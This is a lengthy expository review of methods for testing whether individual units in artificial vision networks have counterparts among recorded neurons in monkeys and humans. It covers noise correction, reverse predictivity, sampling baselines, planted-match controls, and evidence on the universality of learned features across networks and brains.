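The choice of metric would matter less if a good linear match guaranteed that single units matched too. *Contravariance Theory* proves that it does under certain conditions. Suppose exact linear maps relate two networks at one layer, before rectification, and at the next layer. A rectifier puts a bend in each unit's response at zero. If the networks' units had different axes, the bends would fall in different places, and the next layers would not be linearly related. Every unit whose bend affects the next layer must therefore have a match in the other network.

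The guaranteed fraction of matched units is *m*/*d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of such bends that the task requires. If a task required 200 bends from a layer of 256 units, up to 56 units could still lack a match. Other versions of the theorem allow for approximate similarity, but any version would be difficult to apply to a brain because researchers record the firing rates of a small sample of neurons, whereas the theorem concerns whole populations and their summed inputs.

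### Noise correction and misleading averages

Researchers can correct a unit's correlation with a neuron in the same way that Ding and colleagues corrected their digital twins' scores, by dividing it by the highest value that the neuron's variability allows. This noise ceiling is √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the neuron's averaged responses (the correlation expected between two such averages from separate sets of repeats). If both systems are noisy, the divisor is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) gives the equivalent for RSA between two animals, A and B:

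RSA(A₁, B₂) / √(RSA(A₁, A₂) × RSA(B₁, B₂))

The subscripts refer to two halves of the repeats. An ordinary network unit's response doesn't vary across repeats, so only the neuron's reliability matters when comparing the two.

The correction can be large. For the IT recordings in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, the median noise ceiling was 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other. A channel with a ceiling of 0.71 would have an expected correlation of only 0.71 with a unit that matched it perfectly, so someone who required an uncorrected correlation of 0.8 would reject the match.

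Noise correction doesn't make a measurement more precise. Dividing a correlation of 0.2 ± 0.1 by a noise ceiling of 0.25 gives 0.8 ± 0.4. If researchers correct the scores of hundreds of neurons and then choose the highest, they may select a neuron that scores high only because they measured it badly. When researchers predict a unit's activity from neurons by regression, noise in the neurons also changes the regression weights, and dividing the final score by a ceiling doesn't undo that.

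Even a well-corrected average can hide missing units. Suppose neurons predict 241 of a layer's 256 units with a correlation of 0.8 and the other fifteen with a correlation of 0. The mean is still 0.75 and the median 0.8. A family the size of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors could be absent from the recordings with little effect on either number. Researchers should therefore report the score for every unit.

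Metrics can also neglect features that account for little of the variation in a population's activity. Suppose that two independent dimensions account for 90% and 10% of the variance in a brain area, and that a network contains only the larger. Regression would explain 90% of the variance, but CKA would be:

0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

Cloos and colleagues found the same weakness in real recordings from monkeys. They adjusted random numbers until the numbers scored as highly similar to the recordings on a chosen metric. In one dataset, CKA approached its maximum while the numbers still lacked information about the monkeys' task that the neurons carried. They also found no general threshold for a good score. In another dataset, the score at which the numbers carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric.

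Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see which dimensions a prediction recovers. They used fMRI scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs several times, and analyzed areas from V1 to the human equivalent of V4. For each area, they split the repeats in half, predicted one half from the other, and identified the patterns of activity that they could predict consistently. They then predicted the area's responses from another person's brain or from a network, and calculated how much of each pattern the prediction recovered:

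*c*ⱼ = ‖*Q*ᵀ*v*ⱼ‖²

Here *v*ⱼ is one of the consistent patterns, and the columns of *Q* describe all the patterns that the prediction can produce. The value is 1 if the prediction can produce *v*ⱼ completely and 0 if it can't produce any of it.

Nakamura and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same design. In 29 comparisons, the two predicted the brain with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. Yet in 23 of the 29, their average recovery of the ten leading patterns differed by more than 0.035. Only a tenth of the comparisons between equally accurate human brains showed a difference that large. The trained network recovered more in 21 of the 23. The difference remained when the researchers fixed the number of dimensions each prediction could use, so it doesn't simply reflect more complicated predictions from trained networks.

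These results show that similar accuracy can hide different omissions, but the method can't yet identify a missing counterpart. Three patterns accounted for 88.6% of the weight on average, so a feature that only a few neurons represent might not appear among the leading patterns. The patterns are also unlabeled, and each fMRI measurement combines many neurons.

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compares three models with a simulated brain that represents five known properties of an object: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One model represents all five, another only the two positions, and a third only the other three. Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the most similar weighted sums in two systems, scored all three models at 0.99. Procrustes and several other metrics gave the incomplete models lower scores, but the scores didn't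 show which properties each model lacked. Kamitani could identify the missing properties by testing a change in one property at a time. Someone looking for a particular unit's counterpart can run a similar test, because they already know which feature to vary.

### Tests with a known answer

When Khosla and Williams compared networks with fMRI scans, linear regression ranked several visual pathways and network designs similarly. Soft matching distinguished between them, ranking convolutional networks and the pathway for object recognition higher, as many neuroscientists would expect. But that agreement doesn't prove that the metric is right. A better test is to apply it to a system whose correct match is already known.

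In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used an artificial neural network in place of a brain. They tried to identify its design by comparing its responses with those of six candidate networks. One candidate had the correct design but, in most cases, different random starting weights. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer and added no noise, so the task was much easier than with a real brain.

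Linear regression usually ranked the correct design first, but in several layers it ranked a wrong one first. In some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, although it has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks. CKA always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes by a small margin. Both metrics worked better with photographs and pictures of objects than with textures and noise, although the texture set was much smaller (135 images, versus at least 3,000 in the others). Han and colleagues estimate that realistic coverage would be 1 to 200 units per layer, far below the 3,000 they used.

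One study found that AlexNet predicted recordings from macaques about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. A score that looks low may therefore be as high as the method can produce, even for two systems of the same design.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise to this kind of test, using human judgements instead of neural recordings. In the original experiment, people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million of these choices and matched each network's variability to people's. They then generated artificial choices from one network, refitted all 20 from scratch, and checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best. Even with millions of artificial choices, they identified the right network less than 80% of the time. Guessing would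 succeed 5% of the time, so the method worked fairly well, but its errors consistently favoured certain networks.

Stricter metrics don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on networks with neuron-like noise that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Soft matching gave low scores even to the same layer in two of these networks. A very flexible nonlinear mapping made different layers look too similar.

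Linear regression predicted the same layer's outputs only moderately well, but it was much better at predicting the sums each unit computes before applying its nonlinear function. Recorded firing rates correspond more closely to the outputs. A linear prediction of a unit could therefore be poor because of the nonlinearity, even if both systems compute nearly the same sums.

### Planting a match

These tests check whether a metric can identify the right network or layer. A claim that one unit has no counterpart needs a more specific positive control, in which researchers add a known match to the data and check that they can find it:

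1. Calculate the unit's responses to exactly the images that the animal saw.
2. Turn them into an artificial neuron by scaling them to realistic firing rates and adding as much variability as real neurons have. If each recording channel combines several neurons, mix the artificial one with others in the same way.
3. Insert the result into the real recordings in place of a randomly chosen channel, and apply the usual reliability filter.
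4. Run the search with the same metric and cutoff as before.
5. Repeat this many times, and also run the search on versions of the data without a match to count false alarms.

The fraction of runs that find the planted neuron estimates the detection probability, *d*. The 1% upper limit calculated earlier for a failed search of 298 channels assumed perfect detection. If 60 of 100 control runs find the planted neuron, the limit rises to 3/(298 × 0.6), or 1.7%. If only 5 runs find it, the limit is 20%, and the failed search is very weak evidence that the counterpart is missing.

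Success could well be that rare. If a channel has a noise ceiling of 0.71 and combines five equally active, independent neurons, its expected correlation with a unit that perfectly matches one of them is about 0.71 × 0.45, or 0.32. A cutoff of 0.5 would miss nearly all such matches. Lowering it to 0.3 would find more of them but also accept real neurons that only partly resemble the unit. The runs without a planted match help show how often that happens.

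The control also shows whether the images were suitable. If none of them excites the unit strongly, the planted neuron's responses will be mostly noise and the search will usually miss it.

Researchers should plant the signal in a form that fits the claim. They should put the whole signal into one artificial neuron to test whether any single neuron has the unit's tuning. To test whether the brain area carries the feature in any linear code, they should divide the signal among many neurons and try to recover it by regression.

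An exact copy of the unit is easier to find than a real counterpart, which would probably differ from it in small ways. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both have high-low frequency detectors, so researchers could run a harder test by searching a small, noisy sample of AlexNet units for a match to one of InceptionV1's detectors.

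## Do recordings from monkeys show that some network units have no counterpart?

The strongest numerical evidence that some units lack a counterpart comes from using linear regression to predict units from neurons. Researchers usually predict recorded neurons from a network's units, and the accuracy of those predictions is the network's forward predictivity. Muzellec and Kar instead predicted the units from neurons in macaque IT, and called the accuracy reverse predictivity. The neurons predicted many units badly, which the researchers took as a sign that networks use features the brain doesn't. Whether they are right depends on how well a few hundred neurons could have predicted the units if the brain did use all of those features.

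### Predicting a unit from neurons

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* describes the calculation for 168 recording sites in macaque IT. The data are each site's responses to 3,200 images, averaged over 50 showings, and the responses of every unit in one layer of a network to the same images. For each unit, the researchers then do the following:

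1. Divide the images into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups (2,560 images), fit a ridge regression that predicts the unit's response from a weighted sum of the 168 sites' responses.
3. Use the same weights to predict the unit's response to the other 640 images.
4. Repeat the last two steps, leaving out a different group each time.
5. Correlate the predicted responses with the actual ones, correct for noise and square the result.

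The score is the share of the unit's variance that the sites explain:

explained variance = (*r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂))²

Here *r* is the correlation, and √(ρ₁ρ₂) is the noise ceiling, calculated from the two reliabilities as before. If *r* is 0.5 and the noise ceiling is 0.8, the score is 39%, instead of 25% without the correction. Reverse predictivity is the average score over all units. Forward predictivity is calculated the same way, but with the roles of sites and units swapped and the scores averaged over sites.

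In this calculation, a "unit" is one channel at one image position, not a whole channel. A channel could therefore be easy to predict in the middle of the image, where IT neurons respond well, but hard to predict in a corner. To claim that the channel has no counterpart, a researcher would need to check all its positions.

### Units that IT did not predict

Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, planes and faces, on indoor and outdoor backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they also used 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an early conference report on the project, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques.

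Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. The two monkeys' neurons, however, predicted each other about equally well in both directions. The researchers concluded that the one-sided result between networks and monkeys came from a real difference in what the two represent, and they described the poorly predicted units as reflecting "biologically inaccessible dimensions".

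That description is broader than the experiment. The researchers recorded from IT, so a unit they could not predict might still match neurons in V1 or V4. This matters for high-low frequency detectors because they occur in fairly early layers, so a counterpart in IT would be surprising. A unit might also respond to something that hardly varies across pictures of ten objects, so its responses to those pictures would reveal little about its usual tuning.

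The researchers also linked the units to behaviour. The monkeys did 45 tasks, one for each possible pair of ten objects, in which they had to tell the two objects apart. The researchers collected responses from 80 people as well. They compared the 10% of units that IT predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted how well both people and monkeys distinguished the objects. The conference report describes the asymmetry as consistent across four network designs, including AlexNet and a vision transformer.

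This result makes the "common" units more interesting as models of object recognition, but it is weaker evidence that the "unique" units are foreign to the brain. The images differ mainly in which object they show, so a unit that responds strongly to object identity is probably both easier to predict from IT and better at predicting behaviour. The conference report describes a similar pattern within the monkeys, where IT neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted well were better at predicting human behaviour. The neurons that were harder to predict and worse at predicting behaviour are still biological, so these two traits can't be a reliable sign that a unit has no biological counterpart.

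Reverse predictivity can also vary for the same unit and brain area. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* describes recordings from two macaques (155 and 109 reliable sites) that saw the same 1,320 images both passively and while telling objects apart. The 38 networks, all trained to recognize objects, matched IT less well during the task, although the researchers had expected a better match. Some units might therefore look more "unique" when the animal is doing a task than when it is only watching.

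### What a few hundred neurons can predict

Suppose a network and a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex represent exactly the same 500 features, all independent and equally strong. Each network unit and each neuron responds to its own random weighted sum of these features. Because no feature is missing from the brain, a weighted sum of enough neurons would reproduce any unit perfectly.

Now suppose that researchers record 168 of the neurons without any noise. Their responses can vary in only 168 independent ways, while a unit's response depends on all 500 dimensions. The share of an average unit's variance that these neurons can predict is:

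168/500 ≈ 34%

When researchers predict neurons from network units, they have access to the whole network. With at least 500 units and enough images, they can predict every neuron perfectly. Forward predictivity is therefore 100%, while reverse predictivity is 34%, even though the two systems represent the same things.

If researchers record 168 neurons from a second monkey with the same 500 dimensions, each monkey's neurons predict 34% of the variance in the other's. The mappings between the monkeys are symmetric because the samples are the same size. Sampling alone would therefore produce both the asymmetry between monkey and network and the symmetry between monkeys.

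Sampling the network as sparsely as the brain would remove the asymmetry, but it would not show whether the brain lacks some of the network's features. If researchers used only 168 random units to predict the neurons, forward predictivity would also fall to 34%. The two scores would still match if the brain lacked some features. Suppose that the network has 300 extra dimensions, for a total of 800, and that each unit mixes all of them. The 168 neurons would then predict 168/800, or 21%, of an average unit. The 168 units would also predict 21% of an average neuron, because the extra dimensions in their responses would interfere with the prediction.

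A more useful comparison is between how well the recorded neurons predict network units and how well the same neurons predict another monkey's neurons. The table shows both reverse scores for the two imaginary networks.

| Neurons recorded | Another monkey's neurons | Units in a network with the same 500 dimensions | Units in a network with 300 extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
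| 168 | 34% | 34% | 21% |
| 288 | 58% | 58% | 36% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

If the network has nothing that the brain lacks, the neurons predict its units as well as they predict another monkey's neurons, at every sample size. If the network has extra dimensions, the neurons predict its units less well at every sample size, and the scores level off at 63%. Researchers can check for lower scores using the neurons they already have. To estimate where the scores level off, they need to repeat the analysis with a quarter, half and all of the neurons and extrapolate the curve.

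In their preprint's abstract, Muzellec and Kar base their conclusion on the symmetry of predictions between monkeys. York University quotes Kar as saying that the brain cannot predict many of a model's features as well as the model predicts neurons, but that this is "not the case" between two brains. His remark could mean that the mappings between brains are symmetric, or that one brain predicts another better than it predicts a network. Only the second would count against the sampling explanation. Neither the abstract nor the university's summary compares how well one monkey's neurons predict another's with how well they predict a network's units, or describes how these scores change with the number of neurons.

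The comparison doesn't require new animals because the recordings are public. According to *Software & Code*, the project's software page, the published code can map a model to a monkey, a monkey to a model, one monkey to another, and one model to another. Other researchers can therefore run all four mappings on smaller and smaller samples of neurons.

Real recordings are noisier than the example, which lowers the reverse score. If each neuron's averaged responses had a reliability of 0.7, the 168 neurons would predict only about 22% of an average unit, even with the best possible weights. Correcting for noise could bring the score back to 34% at most. Noise would also affect predictions of another monkey's neurons, which is a further reason to use those predictions as the baseline.

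### Strong and weak dimensions

In a real brain or network, a few dimensions account for much of the variance, and many weaker ones account for the rest. This makes an average unit easier to predict from a small sample than if all dimensions were equally strong, but it also makes some units much harder to predict than others.

Let *s*ᵢ be the share of the total variance that dimension *i* accounts for. If *n* noiseless neurons each respond to a random mixture of the dimensions, the share of dimension *i* that they recover is approximately:

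*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + κ), where κ is set so that Σᵢ *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + κ) = *n*

The shares add up to *n* because each neuron supplies one dimension's worth of information. κ is the strength at which the neurons recover half of a dimension. With 500 equal dimensions and 168 neurons, the formula gives 34% for each dimension, as before.

Suppose instead that strength falls in proportion to 1/*i*, so that the tenth dimension accounts for a tenth as much variance as the first. The same 168 neurons now predict about 72% of an average unit. But a unit that responds to only one dimension could score almost anything:

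| What the unit responds to | Predicted from 168 neurons | Predicted from 336 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest dimension | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10th | 90% | 98% |
| 100th | 47% | 82% |
| 500th | 15% | 47% |
| A feature the brain lacks | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the brain has the 500th dimension, but a unit devoted to it would probably be classed as "unique". Comparing the unit's score with those of another monkey's neurons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because most of those neurons respond mainly to stronger dimensions and would score much higher. Recording more neurons would help more, because doubling the sample triples the unit's score, while the score for a feature that the brain lacks stays at zero.

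Noise and a limited number of images would make the contrast less clear, since a real regression may not find the small weights needed to recover a weak dimension. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect with the planted-match control, by spreading an artificial feature of known strength thinly across the recorded neurons and checking how much of it the regression recovers. If the regression recovers most of a feature that accounts for only 0.1% of IT's variance, a unit that scores zero is unlikely to correspond to a feature that accounts for more.

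### Changing the network instead of the recordings

If reverse predictivity depends on how a network spreads its variance over dimensions, training the network to spread it differently should change the score. *Bidirectional representational alignment* tested this with ResNet-50, using contrastive training because the gap between forward and reverse predictivity is especially large in networks trained this way. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images.

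They described the spread of variance with a single number, the exponent α:

*s*ᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α)

When α is 0, all dimensions have equal variance. As α rises, the leading dimensions account for a larger share of the total variance. The researchers estimated α from dimensions 5 to 15 in one late layer. During training, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between this estimate and a chosen target. They did not change the network's design or use the monkey recordings in training.

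Steeper spectra went with higher reverse predictivity. It was 12% in the ordinary network and reached 29% in the group with the largest α, between 1.2 and 1.6. The same 168 sites could therefore explain more than twice as much of an average unit's variance, and the improvement extended across the layer's units. To measure how many dimensions the layer effectively used, the researchers calculated:

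effective dimensionality = (Σᵢ *s*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

The effective dimensionality of 500 dimensions is 500 if they are all equally strong, but only about 28 if strength falls as 1/*i*. In the trained networks, effective dimensionality fell as α rose.

The training may have made the network's features more like those of IT, or it may have moved more of each unit's variance into a few strong dimensions, which a small sample of neurons can recover easily. The results give some support to the second explanation. Earlier research on visual cortex reported a spectral exponent, α, of about 1, but reverse predictivity was highest in networks with steeper spectra. If reverse predictivity mainly measured resemblance to the cortex, one might expect it to peak near the cortex's value. This comparison is rough, because estimates of α depend on the images and on which dimensions the researchers fit.

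Forward predictivity also fell, which is hard to explain if the features had simply become more brain-like. The paper calls the reduction modest, but its composite score suggests a larger one. The score, which penalizes a gap between forward predictivity *F* and reverse predictivity *R*, is:

2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

The score rose from about 20% to 31%. With *R* rising from 12% to 29%, these scores imply that forward predictivity, *F*, fell from about 60% to about 33%. Because of rounding, the earlier *F* could be as low as 45%, but forward predictivity seems to have dropped by about a quarter or more.

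The spectrum can't be the whole explanation, because some networks trained with the penalty had about the same α as the ordinary network but lower reverse predictivity. The penalty must have changed something else, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably had several effects.

The researchers also analyzed the common units, the 20% of units that IT predicted best, on their own. In the group with the largest α, the asymmetry reversed: IT explained 45% of the variance in these units, while the units explained only 37% of the variance in IT. If poorly predicted units are evidence of features missing from the brain, then this result is evidence that IT has features missing from the common units, which is unsurprising because they are only a fifth of the layer. Which system seems to have extra features can therefore depend on how much of each one the researchers include.

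Other changes to networks have similar effects. *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a summary of a talk about the project, reports that increasing a network's capacity or training it harder on a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity. A larger network may have learned features that the brain lacks, or have more weak dimensions that are hard to recover from a few hundred neurons. Training networks on several behaviourally relevant objectives improved prediction in both directions, so the trade-off can be avoided.

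A reverse predictivity of 12% is hard to interpret without a baseline. It could mean that the brain lacks some of the network's features, but 168 noiseless neurons would also achieve 12% if the brain and the network shared 1,400 equally strong dimensions. In that case, the neurons should predict another monkey's neurons equally badly. If they predicted those neurons at 50%, a shortage of recorded neurons would be a much less plausible explanation for the 12%.

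### How well does one monkey predict another?

Some of a monkey's neurons may have no close match in another monkey. To measure these differences, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) showed eight macaques 640 images for a tenth of a second each in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*. They first tried to pair individual neurons across animals. Some pairs responded almost identically, but the overall match was only partial.

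They then used linear regression to predict each neuron from many neurons in another monkey. The regression explained about 60% of the variance, even after they extrapolated to allow for the limited number of recorded neurons. In the 500-dimension example, extrapolation would have brought the score to 100%, so the two monkeys' IT areas don't seem to be linear mixtures of the same features.

To interpret these scores, Kar and DiCarlo used units from ResNet-50 to make pairs of artificial monkeys whose relationship they knew. In some pairs, the second monkey was an exact copy of the first. In others, it was a linear transformation, a nonlinear transformation or a mixture of the two. They concluded that real monkeys share some responses almost exactly, while other responses differ by linear and nonlinear transformations.

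If IT neurons would predict a network unit at 60% after the same extrapolation, the unit would be as predictable as an average neuron from another monkey. A unit at 40% would be below average, but many real neurons might be too. The 60% figure depends on the images and the assumed shape of the extrapolated curve, so it can't be used as a threshold for every dataset.

Thobani and colleagues base a general method on a similar comparison. They first look for the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. Pairing neurons one to one, for example, is stricter than linear regression because one-to-one pairings are only some of the possible linear mappings. In their method, researchers then use the same set of functions to compare animals with a model, predicting in both directions as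 they would with two animals.

To develop the method, they used the retrained network copies described earlier, whose units' sums were more closely related than their outputs. The researchers therefore built the nonlinear step into the mapping. If *f* is the function that turns a unit's sum into its output, the prediction is:

target = *f*(*W* *f*⁻¹(source))

The mapping first undoes the function to recover the source's sums, then applies linear weights *W*, and then applies the function again. It predicted the other copy much better than ordinary regression did. A far more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, did not do substantially better.

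Muzellec and Kar's software uses ridge regression by default. If neurons and units differ by such a nonlinear step, ridge regression could give a low score to a unit that carries the same information as IT. No one knows the correct function for real neurons, but Thobani and colleagues found that even an approximate version improved predictions between the copies. Researchers could apply that version to the "unique" units and check how many remain hard to predict. They would need to do the same for the other monkey's neurons, whose scores would probably also rise.

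*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes a formal standard for such comparisons. Researchers choose a distance measure and calculate it between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. They compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances to the animals aren't systematically larger than those between animals.

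A model could pass just because there are too few animals. Two monkeys give two results between animals (one in each direction) and two between the model and an animal. These four results can be assigned to the two groups in six ways, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value in a rank test is 1/6, or 0.17. Even a very poor model could not fail at the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight monkeys give 56 results between animals, although these aren't independent because each monkey appears in many of them.

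The baseline between animals also depends on how many neurons researchers record. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* reports that models predict macaque IT about 90% as well as one animal predicts another. This is a forward score, and a model can have thousands of units, while researchers record perhaps a hundred or two neurons from the other animal. In the 500-dimension example, a model would predict the neurons perfectly and another monkey would predict them at 34%, so the model's score would be about three times the monkey's. Without a correction for sample size, forward comparisons can overstate how similar networks are to brains, and reverse comparisons understate it.

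Functional MRI can partly avoid this problem because it covers whole brain regions. Dipani and Ratan Murty found a gap between category-selective units and people's brain regions. This gap is therefore evidence of a real difference between networks and brains, but not evidence that any particular unit lacks a matching cell.

To apply the baseline to a single unit, researchers could divide the monkeys into two groups and use neurons from the first group to predict every neuron in the second. This would give a distribution of scores for real neurons. They would then use the same neurons from the first group to predict the unit and see where its score falls in that distribution. A unit that scores below 95% of real neurons is unusual, but this cutoff would also reject one real neuron in twenty.

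## What does a match or mismatch with brains say about the universality of learned features?

A neuron that matches a network unit is interesting partly because it might mean that any good visual system would learn the same feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculated that artificial networks trained on different tasks form similar features, connected in similar circuits. They called this universality and hoped to find some of the same features in animals. How strongly a matching neuron supports the idea depends on how much the brain and the network had in common to begin with.

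### Do networks become more alike as they grow?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, and that they converge further as they grow and learn more tasks. They give three main reasons. A representation has to meet more constraints to work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer qualify. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best representation is more likely to be among them. Training also tends to find simple solutions, especially in larger networks, which narrows the options further. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains resemble networks because both face similar tasks and have to extract the structure in images and sounds.

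To test the claim, they compared 78 vision networks by their nearest neighbours. For each image, they found the *k* images that each network represents most similarly, and counted how many the two networks had in common:

alignment = average over images of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than networks that did badly. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks about which captioned pictures were similar.

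However, larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. Suppose that two networks with *d* units each produce independent random responses to *n* images. Their expected score on CKA, one of the metrics that ignore rotation, is roughly:

*d* / (*n* + *d*)

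With 1,024 images, two such networks would score about 0.5 if they had 1,024 units each, and 0.89 if they had 8,192. The effect is weaker in real networks, whose units vary together, but it still raises the scores of wide networks. Deep networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

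Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the images for one network, so that its responses no longer corresponded to the other's, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They counted a real score as zero unless it exceeded a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores would pass, and rescaled the rest:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, since two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance. As language models become more capable, they therefore seem to become more similar to vision networks in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. The study didn't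 include brains, but the same inflation could affect any comparison in which researchers pick the network layer that best matches a brain area.

Neither version of the hypothesis implies much about single units, because rotating a network's responses changes the individual units but leaves every image's neighbours unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the convergence claim until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which transformations they ignore. Anyone claiming that a unit has no biological counterpart has to specify the same things.

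Some of the earlier work that Huh and colleagues review is closer to the Circuits version. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues found individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first part of one network to the last part of another with a simple learned layer between them. The combination still worked well when one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. High-low frequency detectors occur in fairly early layers, so it isn't surprising that they recur.

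### Which features recur in 162 networks?

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues asked what networks actually share. They ran 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 networks, and took the activity of the layer just before each network's output. For each network, they calculated how similar this activity was for every pair of photographs. They then approximated the resulting table, *S*, with 50 dimensions:

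*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to pictures of food. Two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.

To find out how often a dimension recurs, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its 161 partners:

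U = (1/161) Σ cos²(dimension, its partner)

The squared cosine is 1 if two dimensions weight the photographs in the same proportions. The researchers used shuffled photographs to correct for chance agreement, much as Gröger and colleagues did.

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. The highest score was about 64% of the practical maximum of 0.84, which is the typical agreement between two separate fits to the same network. Most networks had some widely shared dimensions and some that hardly recurred in other networks.

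The researchers then showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no clear common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by a concept, alone or with a visual property. A dimension's universality had almost no relation to how much it contributed to its network's table of similarities, so the uninterpretable dimensions were not just minor components.

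The reason some dimensions recur is less clear. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs correlated reliably with its average universality, and the type of architecture had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks converge as they become larger and more capable. But Huh and colleagues measured competence on a wider range of tasks and compared neighbours rather than dimensions, so both results could be right.

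Universality was correlated with similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict recordings from macaque IT, and networks with higher average universality predicted them better (r = 0.74). They also split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half. The universal half predicted IT significantly better. It also predicted which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the model-specific half and 33% for guessing.

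Mahner and colleagues cite two earlier studies as further evidence that the structure networks share is closer to activity in human visual cortex than structure found in only one network: Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) and Hosseini and colleagues' *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024).

The correlation of 0.74 is across whole networks, so it doesn't show that every universal dimension exists in IT. Part of it might also reflect the difference between broadly and narrowly trained networks. Of the 162 networks, 25 each learned one narrow task, such as removing noise from images, and had low universality. If those 25 also predicted IT badly, they would strengthen the correlation even if universality was less closely related to IT prediction among the other networks.

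A universal dimension could belong to one unit or to hundreds, because the table of similarities stays the same if the network's axes rotate. The main results also come from the end of the network, whereas high-low frequency detectors occur about a third of the way through. Early layers also share features, but mostly not concepts. When the researchers repeated the analysis a tenth of the way through each network, people judged only 3% of the dimensions to be purely about concepts. More universal dimensions were still easier to interpret there, and networks with more of them still predicted IT better (r = 0.53).

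### What does a matching neuron add?

A good match between an artificial unit and a neuron means that both systems carry the same information and that each has a single unit or cell for it. Looking for a match in an animal is also a more demanding test of universality than looking for the feature in one more network, because an animal such as a mouse doesn't learn to see by sorting labelled photographs. The four networks in which Schubert and colleagues found the clearest high-low frequency detectors had different designs, but all of them learned from ImageNet. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four on whether the feature depends on the training pictures.

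How strongly a match supports universality depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose a universal feature has an 80% chance of turning up in mice. If the feature isn't universal, and the mouse and the network have nothing else in common, the chance of a match might be 5%. A match would then raise a 50% prior probability of universality to 94%. But if something else the two systems share would produce a match 60% of the time even when the feature isn't universal, the same finding would raise the probability only to 57%.

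Brains and artificial networks share a visual world, and the universality hypothesis predicts that systems facing similar scenes and tasks will arrive at similar features. But similar features can also arise without learning. Mahner and colleagues tested 79 untrained networks with random weights and found that their dimensions recurred across these networks with an average universality of 0.223, about as high as for trained networks. The images and the networks' designs must have produced that agreement. However, the untrained dimensions had little in common with trained ones. They scored only 0.047 against them, compared with 0.030 for random noise.

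Neuroscience influenced the design of convolutional networks, so some resemblance to V1 could come from the design rather than from training. Researchers could check this for high-low frequency detectors by looking for them in untrained networks. Random weights seem unlikely to produce a family of detectors that covers every direction, but the test would take little compute.

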